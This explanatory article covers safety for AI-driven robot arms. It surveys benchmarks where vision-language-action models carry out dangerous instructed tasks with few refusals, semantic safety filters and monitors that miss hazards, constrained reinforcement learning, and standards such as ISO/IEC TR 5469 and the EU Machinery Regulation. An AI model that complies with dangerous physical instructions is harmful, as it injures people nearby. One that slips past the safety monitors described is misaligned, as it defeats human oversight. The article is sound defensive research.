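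They trained four VLAs on demonstrations of safe tasks only and compared them in simulation on ten pairs of tasks, each with a safe and a dangerous version. As the models got better at the safe version, they also completed the dangerous one more often. By the end of training, π0 completed 36% of the safe runs and 33% of the dangerous ones. In 61% of the dangerous runs, it reached a nearly irreversible step, such as holding the object directly over the cooktop. So in many of the runs that ended harmlessly, the robot nearly caused damage before it fumbled the task.

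Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with π0 on a real Franka Panda arm, with an operator at the emergency stop and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. Across five task families, π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. In the family that involved handing objects to a baby, it completed the safe task in 89% of trials and the dangerous one in 82%. None of these tasks requires fast or forceful motion, so an arm could do all of them within a cobot's usual limits.

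When the researchers added demonstrations of refusal to the training data, dangerous completions on the real arm fell from 198 in 500 trials to 2, and performance on the safe tasks barely changed. But the refusal demonstrations had the same scenario structure as the test, so the result shows only that a VLA can learn to refuse hazards that somebody has already listed. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs where the safe and dangerous versions look almost alike.

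General-purpose models do not seem to solve the problem either. In September 2026, Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three AI models controlled real two-armed robots and received five deliberately hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which the most cautious agent built on GPT-4 rejected 10% of hazardous household tasks. The two tests differ too much to show a trend, but there is no sign that refusal is improving as fast as skill. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) tested six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks and found generally high rates of harm.

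Nearly all of these scenes come from homes, and some of their hazards, such as a toddler near the robot, are rare in factories. In most of the tests, a person also openly asks for something dangerous, which trained workers would seldom do. The results on misunderstanding, which are the wrong object in LIBERO-Safety and the cases where Claude models misread the room, are probably more relevant to a cobot. Nobody has yet published a comparable test for an industrial bench, so it is unknown how often a VLA would create task hazards there.

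### Four ways to reduce the hazards

| Measure | What it covers | Certifiable today | What the robot loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of tasks, tools and objects | All five kinds of hazard, for the listed jobs | Yes, through an ordinary application risk assessment | Most of its ability to take on new jobs |
| Interlocked gripper or guarded tool | Held objects, some substances, machines nearby | Yes, as a guard or safety function | Any tool or container without its own guard |
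| AI model that judges instructions and actions | Whatever the model recognises | No | Little, apart from false alarms |
| Filter that accepts constraints in words | Whatever the user or a model states | No | Little, apart from unnecessary interventions |

An integrator can restrict what workers may ask for or what lies within the robot's reach. Restricting the instructions is the weaker measure, because a robot can respond to a permitted instruction by grasping the wrong object. If the bench holds only plastic housings and circuit boards, the most hazardous object it can grasp by mistake is a circuit board. With three kinds of part and two places to put them, there are six possible single moves, and an integrator can assess them all. The arm's path is still new each time, but the hazards of the task can again be listed in full. The robot can cope with a shifted tray or an odd grasp, but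 it needs a new assessment for each new product. Many factories might accept that, since a taught program offers less.

Guards and interlocks work regardless of what the policy commands. A spring-loaded sheath can cover a blade until it presses against the workpiece. A dispenser can stay shut until a switch confirms that it is over its tray, and an interlock can stop a machine from starting while its door is open, whether a person or a robot presses the button. In effect, these devices extend the safety layer to the tool, which Universal Robots' own safety system does not protect. Engineers know how to certify them, but each device fits a particular tool. If a robot has a general-purpose gripper, it can pick up a loose knife that the sheath on its own blade does not cover.

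The other two measures keep the robot general but give up certification. Chen and colleagues tested the simplest kind of semantic filter, a separate vision-language model that checks the scene and the instruction and holds the arm still if it detects a danger. The model ran at the start of the task and again about every 20 steps. In the best-performing set-up, it caught every electrical and fire hazard, 93% of hazards to people and 73% of chemical hazards. It missed every hazard to property, a category that includes throwing away a wallet. It also raised false alarms in a third of the safe scenarios used to test for fire hazards and 22% of those for hazards to people, often enough to annoy people working with the robot.

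This is far from a safety function, as a rough calculation shows. If a robot runs day and night and a dangerous situation comes up every eight hours, a filter that misses 7% of these situations fails about every 114 hours. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure in 114 years. Even if such a situation came up only once a year, the filter would fail about every 14 years, which is still eight times too often. Jindal and colleagues acknowledge this gap by presenting SIL and PL as standards that AI systems could meet once researchers have closed the gaps in their benchmark.

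More elaborate filters check several times. Huang's LEASH uses a decision model to review the task, then each action, then each irreversible operation. It reduced harm for all six models and largely preserved their performance. At Google DeepMind, the supervising model does the checking. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. But according to the model card, users should not rely on it for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, so it cannot serve as the certified barrier against task hazards. The company's own framework does not require it to be one. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares Google DeepMind's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of them a perfect barrier.

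Language-conditioned filters let the user state the constraint, for instance that the robot must not disturb a certain glass. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, start from a function *h* that is negative whenever the robot is violating the constraint. The value of a state *s* is then

*V*(*s*) = min{ *h*(*s*), maxₐ *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) }

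where *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows action *a*. *V* is the worst value of *h* that the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can from now on, so a negative *V* means that it can no longer avoid a violation. Tabbara and colleagues train a network to estimate this quantity for each action the policy proposes, given the camera images and the constraint in words. If the estimate is above a small margin, the action goes through. Otherwise the filter samples alternatives and picks the one closest to the original that passes. In pick-and-place, wiping and stacking tasks, the filter reduced violations and transferred partly to constraints that it had not met in training.

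The weak point is *h*, which an engineer can write down as a distance when the hazard is a fixed obstacle. Tabbara and colleagues point out that no such formula exists for a spill, a toppled stack or a heavy item on a fragile surface, and they examine using vision-language models to judge whether a failure has occurred. A filter that relies on those judgments will miss any failure the models overlook.

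The same goes for filters with a stronger mathematical basis. In *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gu, Cheng and Gao (2026) use a large language model to identify unsafe arrangements in the scene, such as liquid above electronics. A control barrier function, a condition on each motor command that keeps the robot inside a defined safe set, then enforces rules against them. They describe this as guaranteed safe operation well beyond collision avoidance. The guarantee can cover only the rules that the language model produced. If the model omits the rule about liquid above electronics, the filter will enforce all the others and still let the robot carry a full cup over an open control cabinet.

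## The view that the policy itself must be trained to be safe

A filter doesn't change the policy, so a policy that outputs a dangerous action once will probably output a similar one whenever the scene looks the same, and the filter has to block it every time. Many robot-learning researchers would rather train the policy itself to keep force and speed low and to leave other objects alone. They argue that a robot that depends on something else to stop it is not useful or safe enough.

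A policy that triggers protective stops is less useful because each stop interrupts the work. In *CompVLA*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2026) had a Franka Research 3 arm wipe letters off a whiteboard. Policies that output only positions tended either to lose contact with the board or to press so hard that they triggered the arm's built-in safety stop, which ended the attempt. One of these policies, π0, erased 17.8% of the letters.

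The point about safety is harder to establish. A stop triggered by force comes only after the force has begun to rise, which may be too late. In *SafeVLA-Bench*'s simulated runs, force typically stayed above its limit for one to four control steps, at most 200 milliseconds, with little warning. A policy that slows the arm just before contact can avoid the spike. A speed limit in the safety layer can too, but it slows the arm wherever it applies, even when no contact is coming.

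### Successful runs that break safety limits

Current policies are far from gentle. SafeVLA-Bench adds eight safety conditions to two existing sets of simulated tasks, without changing the tasks themselves. For example, contact forces must stay below 200 newtons, objects that are not part of the task must not move more than 5 millimetres, and a held object must not tilt more than 15 degrees while the robot carries it. A condition applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

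The benchmark covers 24 VLAs. On tabletop tasks, the fifteen that succeeded more than 90% of the time still broke a condition in 18% to 28% of runs. On kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke one. Five policies tested on the kitchen tasks from the same starting positions had success rates ranging from 43.1% to 81.9%, but their share of safe runs stayed between 49% and 52%. This would be expected if training rewards a policy for matching demonstrated actions or reaching the goal but does not penalise rough behaviour along the way.

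These figures are not injury rates, because the scenes contain no people. The simulator also smooths out short impacts, so the peak forces are partly artefacts. Some tasks may be impossible to complete within the limits, since every successful run of every policy broke a condition when robots moved an object from a drawer to a counter. But a small pilot on a real arm also found that 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

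*SPECOLA* (2026), a tool for checking robot behaviour against written specifications, provides an example from a simulated task in which a robot switches on a stove and puts a coffee pot on it. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and π0.5 in all 50, but they exceeded 140 newtons, a contact limit taken from ISO/TS 15066, in 42 and 47 of those runs respectively. Each time, a finger of the gripper was pressing the stove's button. A worker's fingertip caught between the gripper and the button would be subjected to about the same force.

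### Penalties, budgets and SafeVLA

Most attempts to train for safety use reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earn more. The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot does something unsafe, but the engineer has to choose the size of the penalty. If it is too small, rough behaviour can still earn a higher total reward, and if it is too large, the policy with the highest reward may be one that hardly moves the robot.

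A constrained Markov decision process replaces the penalty with a budget. The engineer defines a reward *r* for progress on the task and a separate cost *c* for violations, and looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ *r*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ *c*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)] ≤ *d*

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *d* the budget, and γ a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. E stands for the average over many runs. The usual solution, the Lagrangian method, puts a price λ on each unit of cost and adjusts that price during training:

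min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: E[Σ γᵗ (*r* − λ*c*)] + λ*d*

Training alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty weight λ and updating λ. To update λ, it measures the average cost *J* of recent runs and changes λ by α(*J* − *d*), where α is a small step size and *d* is the cost limit. The penalty weight therefore rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below.

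*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a separate project from SafeVLA-Bench, applied this method to a VLA that controls a simulated mobile robot with an arm. The robot had to find an object in a home, pick one up from a surface, or do both. The homes contained five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles that had dropped out of view, groups of fragile items, objects balanced on an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each violation added 1 to the cost. The budget was 20% of the cost accumulated by FLaRe, a method that trains only for the task.

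| Training | Find an object | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the task only (FLaRe) | 82.2% success, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| FLaRe with costs subtracted from the reward | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Total cost over the three tasks fell by 83.58%, and success rates rose slightly. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that cost may be low only because a run ended early, but that is unlikely here because success rates rose. The worst runs also improved, with an upper bound on cost about a thirty-fifth of FLaRe's. When Zhang and colleagues trained in simple one-room scenes without hazards, the cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0.

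In the hardest task, the robot still committed about eight violations per run, close to its limit. The method was designed to reduce violations, not eliminate them. The violation count also treats a light brush against a wall the same as a hard collision, and none of the five hazards involves a person. So SafeVLA shows that a VLA can learn to commit fewer violations without losing skill, but it provides no evidence about contact forces on a human body.

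Reinforcement learning is also difficult because the policy learns what is unsafe partly by doing it. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that a robot's unsafe exploration, unlike a chatbot's, has physical consequences. Researchers therefore train mostly in simulation. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a learned video model to predict the future safety costs of an action. In both cases, the policy learns from predicted forces or costs, which may differ from those on a real bench.

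### ContactRL and the human palm

*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a cobot's work, because the robot has to touch a person. Its policy controls a Universal Robots UR3e arm that takes small objects such as screws from an open palm, with a limit of 50 newtons on the force against the hand. The policy was trained in a simulator where the hand was a flat plate weighing half a kilogram.

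The reward has terms for reaching the object, keeping force low, moving smoothly, and taking smaller steps near the hand. Contact earns a bonus of 500 points. The force term is 50 − *F*, where *F* is the force in newtons, and has a weight of 2 in the final version. Without the smaller terms, a touch of 10 newtons earns 580 points, and a blow of 100 newtons, twice the limit, still earns 400. The policy therefore earns far more for hitting the hand that hard than for never reaching it, and it is gentle only because gentle contact earns even more.

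This was enough to change its behaviour a great deal. A policy with a reward only for reaching exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of simulated episodes. Adding the force term reduced that to 13%, and the full reward to 0.2%. Mulkana and colleagues then compared the result with two established methods of constrained reinforcement learning:

| Method | Success | Mean force | Violations of the 50 N limit |
|---|---|---|---|
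| ContactRL | 87.2% | 9.9 N | 0.20% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) | 33.3% | 6.1 N | 2.41% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.6% | 14.8 N | 0.20% |

CPO had the lowest mean force but by far the most violations. Its forces had a standard deviation of 44 newtons, about seven times the mean, so they were usually very low but occasionally high. ContactRL's 0.20% violation rate is based on a single violation, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

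Mulkana and colleagues supplement the trained policy with a shield based on a control barrier function. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield checks the gripper's kinetic energy against a limit of 0.30 joules. With their figure of 0.93 kilograms for the moving mass, this limit allows a speed of about 0.80 metres per second. If the policy commands a higher speed, the shield reduces it without changing the direction.

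In simulation with random variation in the actions, the unshielded policy's speed and energy oscillated and sometimes jumped late in the approach. With the shield, they fell smoothly. On the real arm, twelve people took part in 360 handovers, and the force stayed below 10 newtons in all of them and below 7 in 95%. All 360 used the shield, so the experiment did not measure how hard the policy would have pressed without it. The participants were told to be careful, and some moved their hands to help the robot, which came within a centimetre of its target only half the time.

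The researchers' claim that the energy limit guarantees a force below 50 newtons seems too strong. If the hand behaves like a spring, it must give way by 12 millimetres to absorb 0.30 joules at a peak force of 50 newtons. A hand held out in the air can move that far, but one lying flat on a bench cannot. Limiting force also does little to limit pressure. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), the permissible speed is proportional to the contact area, so the robot must approach much more slowly with the tip of a screw than with a smooth cube.

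### Force as an input and stiffness as an output

It is hard to tell a light touch from a hard push using camera images alone. Several recent VLAs therefore also use readings from a wrist force sensor or the motors. *FAVLA* (2026) predicts upcoming changes in contact force and uses fast force readings to correct actions while the slower vision-language model is still processing older images. *FAWAM* (2026) predicts future forces together with each action chunk. *FD-VLA* (2026) instead estimates force from images and the robot's state, so the finished robot needs no force sensor. This saves money, but the estimate would be a weak basis for protecting a hand that the camera cannot see.

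One of the latest models, *FR-VLA* (2026), learns when force is relevant to the current action and how much weight to give it. It had the highest mean success rate on five contact tasks with two real robots. Researchers in this area still mainly measure task success, and a robot that is better at inserting a plug is not necessarily gentler with people.

Knowing the force helps only if the arm can respond to it. Most VLAs output positions, and a controller drives the arm towards them. An impedance controller instead makes the gripper behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target. With *x* for the distance from the target, *M* for the mass, *D* for the damping and *K* for the stiffness of the spring, the external force is

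*F* = *M*(d²*x*/d*t*²) + *D*(d*x*/d*t*) + *Kx*

When the arm is nearly still, only the last term matters, and force is stiffness times distance. *OmniVIC* (2025) varies the stiffness between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre. If a hand blocks the gripper 3 centimetres short of its target, the gripper presses on it with 30 newtons at the high setting and 9 at the low one. If the target keeps moving while the hand is trapped, the force at the high setting reaches 140 newtons when the target is 14 centimetres from the gripper. A target moving at 250 millimetres per second covers that distance in just over half a second, or about eleven actions of a chunk.

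Kim and colleagues' CompVLA outputs the arm's stiffness in each direction as well as its motion. When the arm wipes a whiteboard, it stays stiff along the board and soft perpendicular to it. To make the arm press, the policy places the target position behind the surface. At a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, a target 3 centimetres behind the surface produces 15 newtons of force. The policy was trained on demonstrations recorded with a force sensor, using stiffness labels that make the arm soft in the direction of the measured force. Across three contact tasks, CompVLA averaged 67.1% success, compared with 54.4% for ForceVLA, which takes force as an input but outputs positions, and 31.5% for π0. It did worse than both at pressing the small button on a cup dispenser, mostly because it missed the button.

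*CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the VLA unchanged and has a separate vision-language model choose the stiffness about once a second. In eight simulated tasks with a force limit of 30 newtons, average success rose from 9.86% to 17.29%, so more than four in five attempts still failed. A separate loop, rather than the vision-language model, handles sudden contact. It reads the force 1,000 times a second and can cut the stiffness to a fifth.

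That fast loop matters because these methods keep the arm stiff in free motion, where accuracy matters, and soften it only for expected contact, so a person who reaches in unexpectedly hits a stiff arm. Even a soft setting does little to reduce the force of the initial impact, which depends mostly on the arm's speed and moving mass. Learned stiffness is therefore more useful for deliberate contact and for reducing the force on a trapped hand than for surprise collisions.

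### Safer examples

Researchers can also train for safety without trial and error by training the policy on better examples. LIBERO-Safety used collision-free demonstrations, but the policies still failed often. Adding more examples does not always help. In *VLA-Stem* (2026), performance after training on obstacle-avoiding paths peaked at 1,500 demonstrations and fell at 2,000.

Training the policy on comparisons between examples may work better. SafeVLA-Bench collected 1,600 runs of π0.5 and formed 607 pairs of successful runs from the same starting position, one safe and one unsafe. It then trained the policy to prefer the safe run in each pair. Averaged over three training attempts, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell only from 99.5% to 98.7%. About one run in eleven still broke a safety condition.

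### What a good average permits

All of these methods make violations rarer, but the budget in a constrained Markov decision process limits only an average. Suppose a cobot's policy has a mean peak contact force of 20 newtons. Since force cannot be negative, at most one cycle in seven can reach 140 newtons, but the mean alone does not rule out a rate that high. Even a policy that exceeds 140 newtons only once in a thousand cycles would do so about every 17 hours at 60 cycles an hour.

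That is about 60,000 times the performance level d limit of one per million hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because excessive force hurts somebody only if a person is in the way. If a person were in the way in one cycle out of a hundred, independently of the policy's lapses, the policy would hit someone too hard about once every 1,700 hours, which is still about 600 times the limit.

An engineer could set the cost to 1 whenever the force exceeds 140 newtons and to 0 otherwise. The expected cost per cycle would then equal the probability of a violation, so the budget would limit that probability directly. But matching performance level d at 60 cycles an hour means no more than one violation in 60 million cycles. SafeVLA's longest training took 25 million steps, and each episode consists of many steps. Violations that rare would almost never occur in training, so the measured cost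 would be zero and the Lagrangian method would lower the penalty on violations.

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) try to avoid relying on averages. They train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the worst future safety margin, much as Tabbara and colleagues' filter does. Training improves only task performance where the critic's estimate indicates that the robot can stay safe, and only safety elsewhere. Across five environments, ShieldVLA's violation cost was 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

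Tayal and Nambi take the most ambitious version of the view that safety belongs in the policy, running the finished policy without any shield. Their results do not justify omitting the shield. The critic learns from finite data, its safety margins come from a vision-language model's ratings of images, and they acknowledge that it inherits errors from both. *VLSA* (2025) makes the general objection that after such training nothing enforces a boundary while the robot is running, so the robot's behaviour still depends on what the network outputs.

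A more modest version of the view is still defensible. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that practical deployments pair learned policies with fixed speed and force limits and keep-out zones. In such systems, training the policy to be safe reduces how often the safety layer acts. If a certified function stopped the arm at 50 newtons and the robot did 60 handovers an hour, ContactRL's reach-only policy would cause about 31 stops an hour, and the final policy about one every eight hours. Even with the same certified function, the robot running the reach-only policy would stop too often to be useful.

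Fewer safety stops also mean fewer occasions when a faulty safety function could lead to an injury. An integrator can mention this in a risk assessment but can hardly use it to justify a less reliable safety function, because a policy that is usually gentle does not reliably change any of the factors that set the required performance level under ISO 13849.

Training may help most with task hazards that no certified function covers, such as a knife knocked off a counter. SafeVLA reduced the average cost of dislodging precariously placed objects from 0.22 to 0.055 per run, and the cost of damaging fragile items from 0.25 to 0.025. The reduction would help an integrator who has no guard for such a hazard, but they would still have to plan for a knife falling in roughly one run out of twenty.

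## The view that machine learning can be allowed inside safety functions

A safety laser scanner, the usual sensor for separation monitoring, sweeps a beam across a plane and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. It cannot distinguish a worker's leg from a parcel cart, so the arm slows down for both. The scanner also misses a hand that reaches in above the plane. A camera with a neural network could distinguish the leg from the cart and might detect the hand as well. Engineers have never produced hand-written rules that recognise people in ordinary images as well as trained networks do.

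Some conclude that protection that depends on detecting people needs machine learning, and that safety rules should allow it under strict conditions. A safety layer can keep an arm away from a person only if a sensor has detected the person, and training the policy to behave more gently does not improve the sensor. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a French explanation of the EU rules, already lists vision systems that detect humans among the AI devices that can affect a machine's safety. The usual proposal is limited to a single-task network that is trained before installation, then frozen, and surrounded by conventional electronics.

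The programmable controllers of the 1980s are a precedent, since engineers first distrusted them and later allowed them in safety functions under IEC 61508. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, describes how software changed the discipline (the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024, reproduces the report in full). Engineers concentrated on random failures of parts when safety functions consisted only of hardware, but had to concentrate on mistakes in design and development once those functions relied on software. Machine learning would require another change of that size, because its failures fit neither category well.

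### Why IEC 61508 fits a neural network badly

The hourly failure rate behind a safety integrity level (SIL) covers random hardware failures, such as a relay contact that welds shut. IEC 61508 classes failures caused by coding errors, such as a wrong comparison, as systematic, and engineers normally give these no rate. They rely instead on prescribed development methods, such as a written specification, reviews, coding rules and tests traced to each requirement.

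The errors of a trained network have a systematic cause but look random. If a frozen network misses a kneeling worker in one image, it will miss the same worker in every identical image. Which image the camera takes next, however, depends on people, light and clutter, so from the outside the misses arrive much as component failures do. Suppose that a situation *s* occurs *f*(*s*) times an hour in a certain workplace, and that *e*(*s*) is 1 if the network fails dangerously in that situation and 0 if it does not. The number of dangerous failures per hour is then

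λ = Σ *f*(*s*) · *e*(*s*)

A network's failure rate depends on the workplace as well as on the network's errors *e*, because the workplace determines the frequencies *f*. A relay's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, but the maker can state a temperature range and a load on the data sheet. A network that misses only kneeling people might almost never fail at a packing bench but fail every day in a workshop where fitters work on the floor. A SIL for the network would therefore mean little without a description of the people and the place.

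The same formula applies to an ordinary program with a bug in it, but engineers can look for a bug by reading the code against the specification, and they can't do that with a network. A developer can specify that the detector must find every person, but nobody can define a person in terms of pixels, which is why the developer used training data. A programmer can also correct a wrong comparison without changing the rest of the code, whereas retraining the network on more pictures of kneeling workers changes a great many parameters at once and may create a new error somewhere else.

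The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives hardly any guidance on machine learning. Its table of software architecture techniques includes artificial intelligence only as a means of fault correction, which has little to do with recognising people. The table makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, though a developer may still use it and justify the choice. More generally, according to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

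The IEC was still preparing a third edition of IEC 61508 when TR 5469 appeared in 2024. In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a presentation on the draft of TR 5469, Egawa and Mariani (2022) report that the draft's developers worked with the team that maintains IEC 61508 and with that team's AI task force.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts each use of AI in two ways. The usage level describes how close the AI is to the safety function:

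| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example on a cobot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can lead to automatic decisions | A network that detects people and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network that reports dirt on a safety camera |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model that writes code for the safety controller |
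| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A model that suggests test cases to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A policy trained to cause fewer protective stops |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and behaviour control | A policy on a separate computer that cannot reach the safety controller |

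The technology class describes how well engineers can assure the AI itself. In Class I, they can develop and review it using existing safety standards. In Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. In Class III, no known methods would do so. One product can contain components from several classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

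At usage level D, the ordinary risk reduction concepts apply to every class. At the other levels, Class I technology can follow existing standards, Class II needs an "appropriate set of requirements", and Class III had no known solution when TR 5469 came out. Except at level D, all training must also end before the system goes into use, because continued learning would move the system away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

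### Where three robots fall

The first case is a VLA on its own computer, with a segregated safety layer that limits speed and force. A VLA that often swings towards people increases the number of demands on that layer, and TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system. The arrangement looks like level D, and the containment view in effect claims that it is, but level D requires that the AI have *no* impact on the safety function. If it were level D, the VLA could belong to Class III and even keep learning during operation.

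The integrator can probably still defend placing the VLA at level D by designing the safety layer for a policy that could make the worst possible demand at any moment. Level D is harder to defend if the risk assessment assumes that a well-trained policy will make few demands. The VLA is then at level C, where a Class III model has no recognised route to approval.

Suppose the safety layer relies on the VLA's output, for example by using its identification of the object in the gripper to choose between the force limit for a plastic housing and the one for a blade. The VLA is then part of the safety function, at level A1, even though it still runs on the same computer. If it mistakes the blade for a housing, the certified hardware will enforce the wrong limit. An open-vocabulary model with billions of parameters almost certainly belongs to Class III, so TR 5469 offers no way to justify this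 design. NVIDIA's arrangement for forklifts, in which the onboard protection is muted when an AI system detects no workers, also seems to put the AI at level A1.

The third robot has a neural person detector used only to trigger the stop. If the arm depends on the detector to stop in time, the detector is at level A1. It has a much better chance than a VLA of reaching Class II, because its task is narrow and its developers can describe the camera position, the lighting and the people it has to detect. If a certified scanner already achieves the required performance level and the network can only add further stops, level C fits better, since TR 5469 puts AI there if it clearly provides additional risk reduction and its failure is not critical. The evidence needed for the same network therefore depends on what happens when it misses somebody.

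### From training data to acceptance criteria

TR 5469 proposes a three-stage realisation principle for technology that cannot be shown directly to comply with existing standards. The stages are acquiring data, deriving knowledge from that data and human expertise (this stage includes training), and processing new inputs into outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, break them down into specific questions, select methods to answer those questions, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods.

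For a person detector, developers might first check whether the data include people who kneel, carry boxes or stand half hidden behind the arm. The method could be a sampling plan, with a minimum number of images for each posture and kind of lighting as the criterion. For the training stage, they might require that small changes in brightness don't change the result. For the outputs, they have to define what counts as correct and over what range of inputs. Egawa and Mariani mention measures for single pixels, whole images, image sequences and complete data sets. The choice of measure matters for a moving arm because consecutive misses add up. At 30 images a second, one missed image delays the stop by about 33 milliseconds, but if the detector misses the same person in 30 images in a row, an arm moving at one metre per second travels a metre.

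Developers then have to show, through an overall argument such as an assurance case, that these criteria fit accepted principles of tolerable risk, for instance keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. TR 5469 describes how to set criteria for a particular application but does not supply the numbers, and developers must convince an assessor that their criteria are strict enough.

### Back-up, supervision and redundancy

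Some of the remedies in TR 5469 concern the system around the network. In the draft that Egawa and Mariani presented, one pattern adds a conventional back-up, which may simply be a stop, and a mechanism that switches to the back-up when it detects unsafe conditions. This works well if the network crashes or the image goes black, but less well if the network misses a person. Its output then looks the same as it would for an empty floor, so some other method has to detect the mistake.

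Supervision limits what the network can do when it is wrong. For example, a supervisor could let the arm speed up to at most 500 millimetres a second when the network finds the area empty. The supervisor doesn't need to know whether a person is there, but the speed it permits must be safe if one is. A human supervisor is not always an improvement. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't know about black ice and takes control because the automated car seems too cautious.

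If neither a safe back-up nor safe limits are available, Egawa and Mariani recommend redundancy, meaning several learned components whose outputs a voter combines. For example, either of two person detectors could stop the arm. If each misses one person in a thousand and their misses are independent, both miss the same person one time in a million. But if the second detector also fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, both fail one time in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. Two networks trained on the same pictures could easily do worse. False alarms from either detector would also stop the arm.

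Redundant systems therefore need to differ from one another. Egawa and Mariani suggest using different development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware, sensors and kinds of AI. Using different sensors probably helps most, because a depth camera and an ordinary camera miss people for different reasons, although neither can detect a person behind a stack of bins.

TR 5469 also includes statistical evaluation among its design measures. Developers would apply the same kind of probability reasoning to a network's errors that they already use for random hardware failures. TR 5469 calls this "a relatively novel approach", which is fair, since it assigns a rate to a kind of error that IEC 61508 addresses through the development process.

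ISO and the IEC are turning TR 5469 into a technical specification, TS 22440, which, unlike a technical report, can set requirements. The project began as a single document and now has three parts: requirements (Part 1), guidance (Part 2) and examples of application (Part 3). ISO/IEC registered Part 1 in May 2024. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project page, and a draft at that stage normally faces another vote before publication. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope covers all AI technologies, with specific detail on machine learning. Part 1 matters most because it could specify what the phrase "appropriate set of requirements" leaves undefined.

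### What EU law requires

The EU adopted its Machinery Regulation without waiting for these standards, and it applies from 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that require third-party assessment. Several are familiar workshop equipment, such as vehicle lifts. The fifth covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving". The sixth covers machinery with such a system built in.

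These categories make up Part A of the Regulation's Annex I. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirms that a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state, must examine every product in Part A. Makers of Part B products can certify themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, but makers of Part A products cannot. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition. These conditions include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risk of a new technology, and machine learning currently meets both.

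If a vision-language-action model (VLA) only moves the arm, and conventional safety functions protect people, the VLA does not ensure a safety function and so does not make outside assessment compulsory. A person detector that triggers the stop does ensure a safety function, but it makes outside assessment compulsory only if it falls under Part A. That depends on whether a frozen network has "self-evolving behaviour", which the Regulation does not define.

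TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) holds that the Regulation's rules on self-evolving systems do not cover fully trained models, which it considers the most relevant in practice. Intertek (2025), another certification company, disagrees, arguing that a frozen network's behaviour evolved during training and that this learned capability matters, not when the learning took place.

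TÜV AI.Lab and Intertek both have an interest in the answer. TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of several TÜV companies, was arguing that machinery should stay under the AI Act, and a gap in the Machinery Regulation helped its case. Intertek sells assessments. The wording favours TÜV AI.Lab, since one of the listed requirements concerns uncontrolled changes to settings or rules during learning phases, and a frozen model no longer has learning phases. But TR 5469 keeps systems that learn in service out of safety functions, so under TÜV AI.Lab's reading, a developer who follows TR 5469 would never build a product that the Regulation requires to be assessed. Legislators seem unlikely to have created two categories mainly for products that careful engineers avoid.

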